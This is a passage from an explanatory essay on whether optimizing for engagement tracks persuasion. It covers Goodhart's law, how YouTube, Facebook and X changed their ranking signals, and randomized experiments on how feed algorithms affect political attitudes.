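For both versions, people who finish the video are more supportive than people who leave. The new edit has a higher completion rate, but support falls by 4.5 points because the confrontational edit puts off both groups. An analyst who knew only the original's figures would expect the higher completion rate to raise support to 54% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40).

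*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Higher surrogate scores must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and among people with the same surrogate score, the treatment must not worsen the outcome. The new edit satisfies all but the last. To check that condition, the campaign has to ask people who saw the new edit what they think, which is the measurement it hoped to avoid. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate causes the outcome, because the treatment may also harm the outcome through another route.

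### Comparing interventions instead of people

O'Keefe's objection to persuasiveness ratings, that a correlation between people is weak evidence about which ad works better, also applies to surrogates. People with plenty of free time will use an app more this week and return more next month, but a change that increases use this week may not bring people back next month. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It describes a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many ads listeners heard. Estimates of the long-term effects that relied on ordinary differences between listeners were often wrong, sometimes even in direction.

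A platform needs to measure the correlation between effects. Across many past experiments, it has to check whether the changes that raised the early signal also raised the later outcome. Chance can still produce a false correlation, because a treatment group that happens to contain unusually enthusiastic users will score too high on both measures. Sigerson and colleagues note that reshuffling users into imaginary experiments, where no treatment has any effect, still produces strong relationships between metrics. One remedy is to split each experiment's participants at random and measure the early effect in one part and the later effect in the other. Swayable's comparison avoided this error because the engagement came from Facebook users and the persuasion scores from survey respondents.

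When platforms have compared short-term and long-term effects in this way, the two have usually gone in the same direction. Netflix found that in 95% of 200 experiments, its decision after two weeks would have matched its decision after two months. Most of the workshop's participants considered reversals rare, but acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce and that companies tend to stop bad experiments early. One exception came when Microsoft's Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

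These comparisons are reassuring for a company that wants to predict later use from early use. They don't show that early use predicts beliefs, because the long-term outcomes were also measures of activity or revenue.

### Goodhart's law

Even if effects on engagement and effects on belief are correlated, the correlation may not last once a system selects for engagement. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the usual statement of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

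The selection formula already includes a mild form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting harder on engagement still produces more persuasion, but less than the engagement scores suggest. If engagement and persuasion have a correlation of 0.1, the most engaging of 16 messages is 1.77 SD above average in engagement but only 0.18 SD above average in persuasion, because most of its engagement comes from things other than persuasiveness. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and describes it as the easiest form to deal with, since anyone who knows the correlation can discount the score.

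The outcome can be worse when a few messages score extremely high for reasons unrelated to persuasion. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. The measure remains useful if the error is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, and a system that picks from these mostly picks options with large errors.

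Attention on social media is uneven. The Chicago Tribune article drew about 270 times as many views as the average link in the Facebook data. Uneven counts alone don't invalidate the selection formula, because choosing the top message depends only on the order, and taking logarithms would even out the counts without changing that order. The formula could fail if the most extreme successes have different causes from ordinary ones, such as a celebrity happening to appear in the shot.

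Strong selection can also push a system beyond the range of its past data. Suppose the campaign's old videos each included up to ten seconds of a furious argument between a driver and a cyclist. Longer arguments kept more people watching, so more of them heard the case for the charge, and watch time and persuasion rose together. A system free to produce any video might fill all 40 seconds with the argument, which would maximize watch time but leave no room for the case. If the campaign had only chosen among its old videos, it might never have discovered this problem.

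In other cases, the signal correlates with the outcome without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may learn to favor length, in which case selecting on its scores will produce longer answers that are no better. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar example from the workshop, in which activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 across past experiments. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending every user a notification that day, but the figure would then no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60.

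*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found Goodhart effects across a wide range of environments in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. So a campaign that confirmed the link between engagement and persuasion on last year's videos would need to survey viewers again about the videos its system now selects, because engagement could keep rising after it stopped predicting persuasion.

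## What did platforms find when they ranked content by engagement?

YouTube and Facebook choose among millions of items for each user, while a campaign chooses among a few dozen messages. Both companies have changed the signals they rank by when the old ones rewarded something they didn't want. Some of what they learned is public through company announcements, leaked documents and outside audits.

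### From predictions to a ranked feed

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe how a typical platform fills a feed. It removes posts that break its rules, narrows the rest to a set of candidates, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order, for instance to avoid repetition. Engagement matters most at the scoring step. Models trained on past behavior predict how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

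score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Suppose the candidate posts for a user's feed include a cousin's graduation photo and the confrontational edit of the congestion charge video. A like has a weight of 1, and the probabilities are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 27 |
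|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Congestion charge video | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.13 |

The photo comes first if the reply weight is below 5, and the video comes first if it is above 5. The user's tastes and the predictions are the same in every column.

A reply weight of 27 times that of a like is realistic. Social Media Today lists the weights that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, which included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the tweet's author then responded to had a weight of 75. Replies are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking, but the company chooses how large.

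*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, and distinguishes four levels at which a company can "maximize" something. The first is the ranking formula, which contains predicted actions such as clicks. The second is the experiment of a week or two that teams use to decide whether to launch a new formula. The third is a comparison, over six to 12 months, between users who received the new features and a holdout group that didn't. The fourth is a company-wide goal, such as the number of people who use the app each day. A company can therefore aim for retention even if its formula contains only clicks and replies. Finding the weights that maximize retention is difficult, because each combination needs a large, long experiment, and estimates from ordinary usage data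 can mislead, as Pandora's did.

Engagement-based ranking increases use. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds mostly in order of posting time. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the normal feeds in such comparisons also include quality scores and other adjustments, so predicted engagement may not account for the whole difference.

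### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

YouTube's recommendations originally favored videos that attracted clicks. This was a flaw because viewers decide to click before they have seen the video. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a promising title and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on another and finds the same thing. The old system counted both clicks in the videos' favor. In a 2012 post to video makers, YouTube used the question "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" to sum up the sort of content that ranking by clicks had encouraged.

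In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to optimize for the time a viewer would spend watching, including any videos watched afterwards. It later announced the same change for search. Some creators had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these changes might not help, because it was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session.

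Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. Cunningham and colleagues add that retention increased in the long run. YouTube took the additional viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and noted that it also brought more opportunities for revenue.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes regret the time they spend watching. In a 2021 account, YouTube gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The company therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime." Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and tests it on answers held out of the training data.

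The ranking formula can use predicted survey answers just as it uses predicted clicks, but the predictions may be poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with actual answers. By the selection formula, choosing posts by such predictions would raise satisfaction only about a fifth as much as choosing them by the actual answers.

Ranking by some measures of quality lowers engagement at first but raises it later. After YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks but had risen above that of a holdout group by three months. Facebook removed several quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for some users. After a month those users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In both cases, a two-week launch test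 would have favored the version that led to lower engagement in the long run.

### Facebook rewards conversation

Facebook also found that its early signals missed posts people valued. Its *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016) observes that people often want to see sad news from a friend but don't press "like" or comment on it. In 2015, Facebook started counting the time people spent on each post. The company's *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) acknowledges that someone may spend ten seconds on a post because they enjoy it or because their connection is slow, so Facebook looked for posts on which a user spent significantly more time than on most others.

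In January 2018 Facebook changed its goal to "meaningful social interactions." Mosseri (2018), the head of its News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranking would favor posts from friends and family and posts likely to start a discussion. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected time on the site to fall.

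In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report from internal documents that the company had another reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and Facebook feared they would eventually leave. Its new point system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment 30 points, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected.

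Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many people said the quality of their feeds had gone down, although one test found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being. Improving well-being was the reason Facebook had publicly given for the change.

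Publishers and political parties learned that the formula rewarded divisive and negative posts. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about the success of his own site's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

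These accounts come from organizations that had lost reach or wanted more of it, and they don't isolate the effect of the ranking. Nieman Lab reported that angry and divisive posts were prominent about 14 months after the change, but noted that such content might have risen anyway. An ordinary experiment on users can't measure the full effect either, because if a party responds to the ranking by writing angrier posts for everyone, the holdout group sees them too.

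Facebook later corrected its ranking mostly by reducing particular weights. In spring 2020 it cut back a term that promoted civic and health posts likely to draw comments and shares as they spread from user to user. Zuckerberg would not extend that change to other subjects if it materially reduced interactions. When Facebook set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users received less misinformation and graphic violence, as Nieman Lab (2021) reports. In 2021 the company also stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

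### An outside audit of Twitter

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, but *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested Twitter's ranking without the company's cooperation. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first 10 tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also retrieved the 10 newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

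Participants then rated the tweets from both lists in random order. Because each person rated both lists, differences between people couldn't explain the results. The chronological list also accounted for whom each participant had chosen to follow.

| Outcome | Engagement-based tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
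| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Of the political tweets Twitter's algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological list. Readers wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

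The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They also reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, so the effects may not have lasted.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's stated preferences rather than preferences inferred from their behavior. They kept the 10 tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one.

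Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A feed like this could become an echo chamber that strengthens readers' existing beliefs. But the researchers didn't find that it changed how readers felt about either side compared with the engagement-based feed. The feed also had only 20 tweets to choose from, which may not have included civil posts by opponents that readers would have welcomed. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

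### Does engagement reveal what people want?

Platforms defend engagement-based ranking by arguing that people's behavior shows what they want. YouTube said in 2021 that "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch." Moehring (2023) writes in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* that managers often describe ranking as an agent that finds content users prefer and saves them the effort of searching. In a September 2026 interview summarized by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that YouTube recommends longer videos because people who watch on televisions want them. PPC Land objected that YouTube also redesigns the pages where people choose videos, so outsiders can't tell how much of the demand comes from viewers.

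The defense has some support. People use chronological feeds less, and Milli's participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices when all topics were counted together. Surveys also have problems. Answers change with the wording, and people can say they want to see more science without spending an hour watching a lecture. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements for reasons like these.

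Critics reply that people often act on impulse in ways that go against their considered preferences. Moehring and colleagues repeat a comparison with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, though the guest had been hoping to eat more healthily. A platform can make the same mistake when someone watches until 2 a.m. *Better Feeds* therefore recommends giving more weight to signals that take thought or effort, such as survey answers, bookmarks and long comments.

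*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm amplified from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

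Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to posts they object to, even though replying takes more effort than pressing "like." Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but in X's published weights, a predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

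Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users argue with a post, the algorithm shows them more posts like it, and they argue again. They haven't tested this directly, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. In a replication, the amplified values aligned slightly with Republicans' own values but still conflicted with Democrats'. Some people may also value arguing with opponents. If so, their replies to posts they disagree with do reflect something they want.

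The conflict between impulse and reflection also varies by subject. Clicks and considered preferences may agree most of the time on entertainment. Milli's participants objected specifically to the political tweets, and several platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had modified their ranking for political and health content. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement as they come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even from people who later say they dislike them. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that such "borderline" videos are more engaging on average. Both could be true, since people use the two services differently and the services reward different actions.

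### Return visits, satisfaction and belief

*Better Feeds* recommends that platforms optimize for long-term user value, which it defines by people's considered preferences and aspirations. To measure it, the report recommends continuous experiments that exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, with published results and independent audits. It also recommends that platforms publish their ranking weights and the metrics they use to judge their product teams.

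Some companies already describe their goals in similar terms. Beaupré said that YouTube aims for long-term value, which it judges by whether people return and feel they got value from the service. He said that no single metric is enough and that the importance of each signal varies by person and device. A like may be more informative on a phone, where the button is easy to press, while viewing time may be more informative on a television. Moehring and colleagues list retention and time spent as TikTok's two main metrics.

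X has changed how it predicts engagement more than what it optimizes for. The code it published in 2026 uses a model based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company, to predict how likely a user is to take each action. It then combines those predictions into a weighted score, as Twitter's older system did.

A platform may not have to give up much engagement to improve what it shows. Moehring modeled comments on Reddit's largest politics community and estimated that a ranking that also favored credible publishers could raise those publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points, while total comments would fall by 2%. The estimates rely on past behavior, and a publisher's credibility rating is weak evidence of whether readers believe a given article.

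The corrections at YouTube and Facebook were all meant to get people to watch longer, interact more, come back or feel more satisfied, or to keep certain content from spreading. None of them targeted what people believe. Satisfaction can even conflict with accurate belief. YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and on such topics it lets ratings of a video's reliability override satisfaction. But those ratings don't measure what viewers believe afterwards.

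Facebook came somewhat closer to optimizing for belief change when it asked users whether the company "cares about you," which is a belief about Facebook itself. But it used such answers to evaluate ranking changes, and most changes had no detectable effect on the answers. One internal document described measures of this kind as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

Some researchers favor "bridging," which promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues suggest that a bridging system could ask users how a post affects their view of political opponents, and rank posts by the predicted answers. The system would then optimize for a change in attitude, although a self-reported and immediate one. Platforms have so far made only limited use of bridging, mainly to choose which user-written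 notes to display beneath posts.

Lasting attitudes are an impractical target for routine ranking decisions because the effects are so small that detecting them takes very large surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as polarization and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, an experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group. For an effect of 0.01 SD, it needs about 157,000. YouTube runs hundreds of experiments at a time and would have to collect answers on that scale for each one.

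## Did engagement-ranked feeds change what people believe?

A feed can change people's beliefs even if nobody at the company is trying to. Randomized experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election detected no such effect on political attitudes. An experiment on X in 2023 detected one when people started using the algorithm, but not when they stopped.

### Switching the algorithm off

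In August 2020, Facebook and Instagram invited American adults to take part in research on the coming election. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the project with outside academics. In one experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some volunteers a feed with the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranking.

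People with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of posts in their feeds from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

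None of this had a detectable effect on political attitudes over the three months of the study. The two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on the issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

Two other experiments in the project altered the usual ranking. One removed all reshared posts, so people saw less political news. From late September to late December 2020, the other cut what people saw from like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. Neither had a measurable effect on polarization.

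The researchers offered several explanations. Three months may be too short, and people's minds are hard to change during a presidential campaign. People with chronological feeds also kept seeing posts from friends whose feeds were still ranked by the algorithm. And politics is a small part of Facebook. Iyer reports that posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw there during the campaign.

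The volunteers weren't typical users either. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the reshares study agreed to take part, and its control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user.

Critics have also questioned Meta's role in the studies. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without outside researchers knowing. It cites a letter to *Science* about the Meta project, "Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?" If Meta's ranking was unusually cautious around the election, researchers would learn little about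 the ranking people normally see by using it as the comparison.

A more basic problem is that nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had already used the algorithmic feed for years. If the feed had lastingly changed their views early on, switching it off for three months might have no effect on them.

### Switching it on

Gauthier and colleagues could test switching in both directions because X let users choose between two feeds. The "For you" tab showed an algorithmic feed that included posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The "Following" tab showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one.

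The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it until a second survey. The 4,965 people who completed that survey did so an average of seven weeks later. X had no part in the study.

The assignment produced four groups, shown here with some of their results. "Investigations" refers to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and Volodymyr Zelensky is Ukraine's president.

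| Feed before and during the study | Used X at least as much as before | Found the Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed | 76.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, switched to algorithmic | 82.1% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic, stayed | 80.5% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, switched to chronological | 78.9% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

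The effect of switching the algorithm on is the difference between the first two rows. Engagement rose by 0.14 SD on a combined measure. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would take a person from the middle of the range past about 5% of other users. People who switched gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and their views on the war in Ukraine moved toward the Kremlin's.

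The effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization was indistinguishable from zero (−0.004 SD). The researchers suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current news story are easier to shift.

Switching the algorithm off (the last two rows) had no comparable effect. Engagement fell by about 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. The attitude index moved 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, and the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. A full reversal of the effect of switching on would have been about −0.12, so the data rule it out. A shortage of participants can't explain the difference, since three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

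These figures compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they stuck to it. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the effect on those who complied is probably slightly larger.

### Accounts that stay in the feed

To see how the algorithm changed people's feeds, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and several hundred agreed. News outlets supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but 11% in the algorithmic ones. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. Conservative posts rose from 31% to 34% of the political content.

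People who had switched to the algorithm also began following more conservative activists. This changed their chronological feeds, even though they weren't using them at the time. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common in those feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the accounts people follow explain the asymmetry. A person who tries the algorithm finds and follows new accounts, which remain in their feed if they later return to the chronological setting. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows such accounts, so switching it off leaves much of what they read in place.

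The same account would explain both the null results at Meta and why leaving a platform altogether sometimes has political effects. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. Those who deactivated it before the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, although that result did not meet the study's own threshold for significance.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, not that the first change caused the second.

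The researchers also did not measure persistence directly. Participants took the second survey while they were still on their assigned feeds, and nobody surveyed them again later. No group switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from people who had used the algorithm before the study began, and from the accounts that people kept following. But nobody knows what the long-time users believed before they first saw the algorithmic feed. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release, therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the effects as "shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed." Showing that would require another survey some weeks after people had switched back.

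One detail in the table fits the researchers' interpretation. After seven weeks, 40.9% of the people who had switched to the algorithm held anti-Zelensky views, compared with 41.0% of those who had been on it all along, so the newcomers seem to have caught up. But the researchers didn't randomly decide who started on which feed, and people who started on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these differences, but the adjustment couldn't account for unmeasured ones, such as how much a person likes to control what they read.

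### Changing particular posts

X's two feeds differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which posts changed people's views. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reranked only one kind of post. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 X users who were Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four of the signs counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the average feed.

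The extension left the feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted more of them for others. Each of these groups had its own control group. The day after the experiment ended, everyone rated the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an earlier version of the article, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw 91% fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than their control group. People who saw 23% more ended up 2.5 points colder. Both 95% confidence intervals run from nearly zero to more than 4 points, too wide to show whether a bigger change in the feed produces a bigger change in feeling. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect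 on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not test whether the change in feelings about the other party lasted longer than a day.

Making feeds less hostile had a small effect on engagement. The earlier version of the article reported no significant change. In the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. An exploratory analysis in the earlier version found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. On that evidence, ranking by engagement may spread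 hostility mainly because it favors political posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether effects like these hold up over months and on other platforms. They compared five alternative rankings, three of them chosen through a competition, with the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One alternative moved compassionate or carefully reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added posts from 95 credible news sources until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people.

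Averaged over the five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Participants felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. The gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so Stray and colleagues equate the change with reversing two and a half years of that trend.

An effect of 0.027 SD is hard to measure reliably. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 survey answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the last survey had 3,739 responses in total. The researchers gained precision by comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones and by combining the five rankings, but the result only just passed the usual test of significance, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. The estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way,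 and the size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. However, Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that questions placed inside people's feeds detected no effects, whereas in the ten-day experiment on X, such questions had shown effects at least as large as those in the final survey.

The rankings had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence or on knowledge of the news, even when they added news to the feed. Participants also reported a slightly worse experience.

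The extension was still running during the last survey, so the effect can last for months if the new ranking stays in place, but it is unknown whether the effect would outlast the ranking. Stray and colleagues reply that this matters less if a platform leaves such a ranking on indefinitely, which it could do. They also expect a larger effect if a whole platform made the change, because people who post would adapt to it and because it would also reach phones, which the extension couldn't.

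### One session on YouTube

The evidence for a "filter bubble" would be stronger if a recommendation system gradually led people into more one-sided viewing and more extreme opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube to test for this. Participants watched or skipped a political video, then chose the next from four options, for up to five videos in a session.

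The researchers made two versions of YouTube's real recommendation network. In the slanted version, three of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one the person had just watched. In the balanced version, two supported that side and two opposed it. Participants chose among the four themselves, so what they watched depended on both the recommendations and their own taste. The slanted version had only limited effects on polarization.

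That is evidence against a rapid slide into extremism, at least within a single sitting, but it has less bearing on slow change. Seven weeks on X moved opinions by only 0.12 SD, so a session of five videos might be too short to detect change at that pace.

Other studies of YouTube use bots, programs that watch videos automatically. Bots that watch partisan videos tend to be shown more of them. But these studies can't measure changes in belief, and they can overstate how much extreme material real viewers see, because bots don't choose videos as people do.

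### Persuasion, exposure or prior taste

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, distinguish between what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, each of which a study could measure. These may form a loop in which people engage with posts that appeal to them, the system shows them more of the same, their opinions shift, and their opinions then affect what they engage with. Stray et al. consider each link likely to exist in some form, but found no study that had measured the whole loop with real users.

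Prior taste, the simplest alternative explanation, clearly accounts for much of what people see in their feeds. A conservative's feed may be full of conservative posts because that person liked and followed the accounts behind them. But prior taste can't explain the average change on X, because the researchers chose at random who would switch.

The algorithm seems to have mostly influenced people who were already inclined to agree with conservative posts. Among Democrats, these posts made up 5.4% of the political content in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and independents, the increase was smaller, from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet they accounted for nearly all of the shift in opinion. The experiment was too small to establish this difference firmly.

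The effect seems to come at least partly from people holding their existing beliefs more strongly. On the investigations into Trump, Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the effect was concentrated among his more loyal supporters. The average change doesn't show how much came from supporters becoming firmer in their views and how much from undecided people adopting those views.

The best-supported reading is that feeds change what people see, and that some of this exposure then changes their views. The X experiment with hostile posts is the strongest evidence, because the ranking of everything else stayed the same. Gauthier and colleagues found similar effects after controlling for how much people used X during the study, so extra time on the site doesn't explain the whole shift.

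The Meta experiments are the main difficulty for this reading, since they changed people's exposure a great deal without changing their attitudes. One possible explanation is that the kind of exposure matters. Posts from like-minded friends are often about holidays or new babies, so removing them takes away very little partisan hostility. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest two other explanations. A few people might change a lot while most don't change at all, which an average would hide. Or opinions might respond to themes that recur over years, which an experiment lasting a few months could not capture.

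The remaining interpretation is that the feed persuades, which would require someone to have chosen the direction of the shift. None of these experiments shows that X meant to make its users more conservative. The 0.12 SD shift would be persuasion if someone at X favored that direction, and otherwise a side effect of how X ranked posts. The survey results would be the same either way.

### Was engagement the cause?

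X's algorithm promotes engaging posts. Posts in the algorithmic feeds averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological ones. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of promoting engaging posts. On that view, conservative posts happened to be more engaging on X in 2023, and the same system might push opinion the other way in a country where the left is more vocal.

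An older study of Twitter gives this some support. It found that the algorithm introduced in 2016 already favored right-wing content. That was years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his politics can't explain that finding. The 2023 experiment also took place about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump.

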